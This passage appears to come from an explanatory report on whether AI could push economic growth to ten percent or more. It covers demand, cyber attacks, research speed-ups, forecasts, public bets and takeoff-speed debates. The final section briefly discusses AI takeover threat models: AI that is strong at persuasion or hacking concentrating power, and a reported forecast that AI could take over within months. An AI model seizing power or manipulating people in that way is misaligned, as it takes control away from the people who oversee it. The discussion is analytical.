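#### Buyers and investors

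If most income goes to people who own machines, companies might struggle to find customers. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 95 percent of it, while owners of capital receive 40 percent and spend half of it. Households then spend 77 percent of all income, and companies have to invest the other 23 percent to keep demand equal to output. If the workers' share falls to 45 percent, households spend 70 percent, and investment has to rise to 30 percent.

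Very fast growth needs more investment, which owners' higher saving could fund. Companies would use the savings to build data centres and robots, and those purchases count as demand. But if companies see sales to households falling and delay investing, the economy could slump during a technological boom.

Governments can prevent that outcome more easily than they can build robots. Central banks can cut interest rates, and taxes on capital can pay for support to displaced workers. Companies are also investing heavily now, before they have the sales to justify it. Weak demand could plausibly cause a bad year or two, but it is a less convincing reason for growth to stay low for 15 years.

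#### Cyber incidents

An attack that shut down payments or power for weeks could destroy a lot of output, but such damage mostly affects the level of output rather than its growth rate. If attacks destroyed 2 percent of world output every year, growth would fall by 2 percentage points in the first year and then return to its previous rate. Attacks would hold growth down for a decade only if they destroyed a larger share of output each year.

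Fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks themselves. After a serious incident, hospitals and banks might disconnect AI systems from their records, and governments might restrict new models. That would slow automation, so the fourth condition matters mainly because it affects the first.

A government could also slow AI deliberately. Some people who expect the fastest progress are asking for a pause until developers can make AI safe. Moll and Imas don't list political choice separately, but it may be a bigger obstacle to explosive growth than demand or cyber attacks.

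#### Research

METR's findings make the fifth condition look more likely than it did when Moll and Imas wrote in September. But the findings cover one company and one kind of research. Research on AI software is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers and often produce a score. Testing whether a battery will last ten years takes much longer.

AI may also change what researchers choose to study. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of scientific papers since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that the range narrows because, when AI helps everyone innovate faster, rivals overtake each invention sooner. A company would then profit from a radical idea for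 a shorter time, so it has less reason to take the risk of looking for one.

However, after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, biologists did more research on proteins whose structure had been unknown. Three times as many papers may well mean less than three times as much progress, but these findings suggest that AI can widen research when it supplies data that didn't exist before.

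A fully automated economy could have double-digit growth without explosive progress in technology. In the table of fully automated economies, growth reaches 11 percent if machines become twice as productive and then stop improving. But double-digit growth within the next 15 years would in practice require explosive progress, because without much faster research nobody is likely to develop machines that can do nearly everything in that time.

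Fast automation of physical work seems the least likely of the five conditions to be met before 2035. The second condition depends partly on it, because people spend more on care and building work only while machines can't do that work cheaply. If robots become good and plentiful sooner than expected, Moll and Imas's argument becomes much weaker.

### Who expects what

The highest forecasts come from people who work in AI. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

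They suspect such people extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. A programmer whose work has changed completely in two years may imagine the same happening in a hospital. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show the forecasts are wrong, since the same people were right about how fast AI would improve.

Growth forecasts in surveys are far below ten percent. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and members of the public. The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5 percent in every group. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

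Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at the same cost and with the same reliability. Economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent in that case, and the experts as a whole about 4 percent. Most of the disagreement among experts came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

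The economists' 3.5 percent looks low for such an extreme case. If robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply as a person, the main weak links holding back growth start to disappear. Respondents were told to allow for slow adoption, and regulation could delay robots for years, but such delays would mostly postpone faster growth rather than prevent it. The survey also came out in March 2026, before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

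A median gives little information about unlikely outcomes. Someone whose median forecast is 2.5 percent growth can also believe there is a one in ten chance of 15 percent growth.

Bets give a better idea of those odds. In August 2026, Moll and the investor Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using this peak means that a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

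At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so neither side has to believe it is 20 percent. The bet also sets a very high bar. Moll would still win if the US economy grew by 12 percent a year from 2028 on, even though Amodei's forecast would then be right.

Matthew Barnett, whose models of wages and remote work appear earlier, has bet on gross world product. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wins if either world output or world energy use rises to more than 130 percent of its previous peak in any year before 2043.

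Ten percent growth is harder for the world to reach than for one country. If the US economy grew by 15 percent a year and all others by 3 percent, world output would at first grow by about 6 percent a year. For the world to reach ten percent with the US still at 15, the other economies would have to grow by more than 8 percent on average.

### Would faster growth come before more powerful AI?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that growth in world output would speed up before extremely powerful AI arrived. He reasoned that before anyone builds AI that can do everything, somebody will build AI that can do almost as much, slightly less well, and businesses will already make a lot of money from it. He expected world output to double within eight years, then within four, before it first doubled within one. Doubling in eight years means growth of about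 9 percent a year, so on this view, growth near ten percent would be a warning that more powerful AI was coming.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose the chance to influence how AI turns out before output accelerates. For example, a company might use its best AI for its own research instead of selling it. AI that is good at persuasion or hacking could also give someone great power without raising world output.

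Events since then fit Kokotajlo's objection better. AI research at Anthropic has become about twice as fast, while American productivity growth has stayed close to its post-1947 average. AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, and the most valuable use of a stronger model may be to build the next one.

Christiano's own timelines have become much shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and is calling for a pause. At 3 percent annual growth, world output takes 23 years to double, so a takeover that soon would come without the warning of an earlier doubling in eight years.

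Some forecasters expect slower progress. In the debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 percent. If Erdil's date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, businesses will have many years to adopt partly capable AI, and output growth could speed up before then, as Christiano originally expected.

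Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests watching progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She would measure how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields make in one calendar year. This measure would probably rise before output does, because a better battery adds to gross world product only when a factory makes it and somebody buys it.
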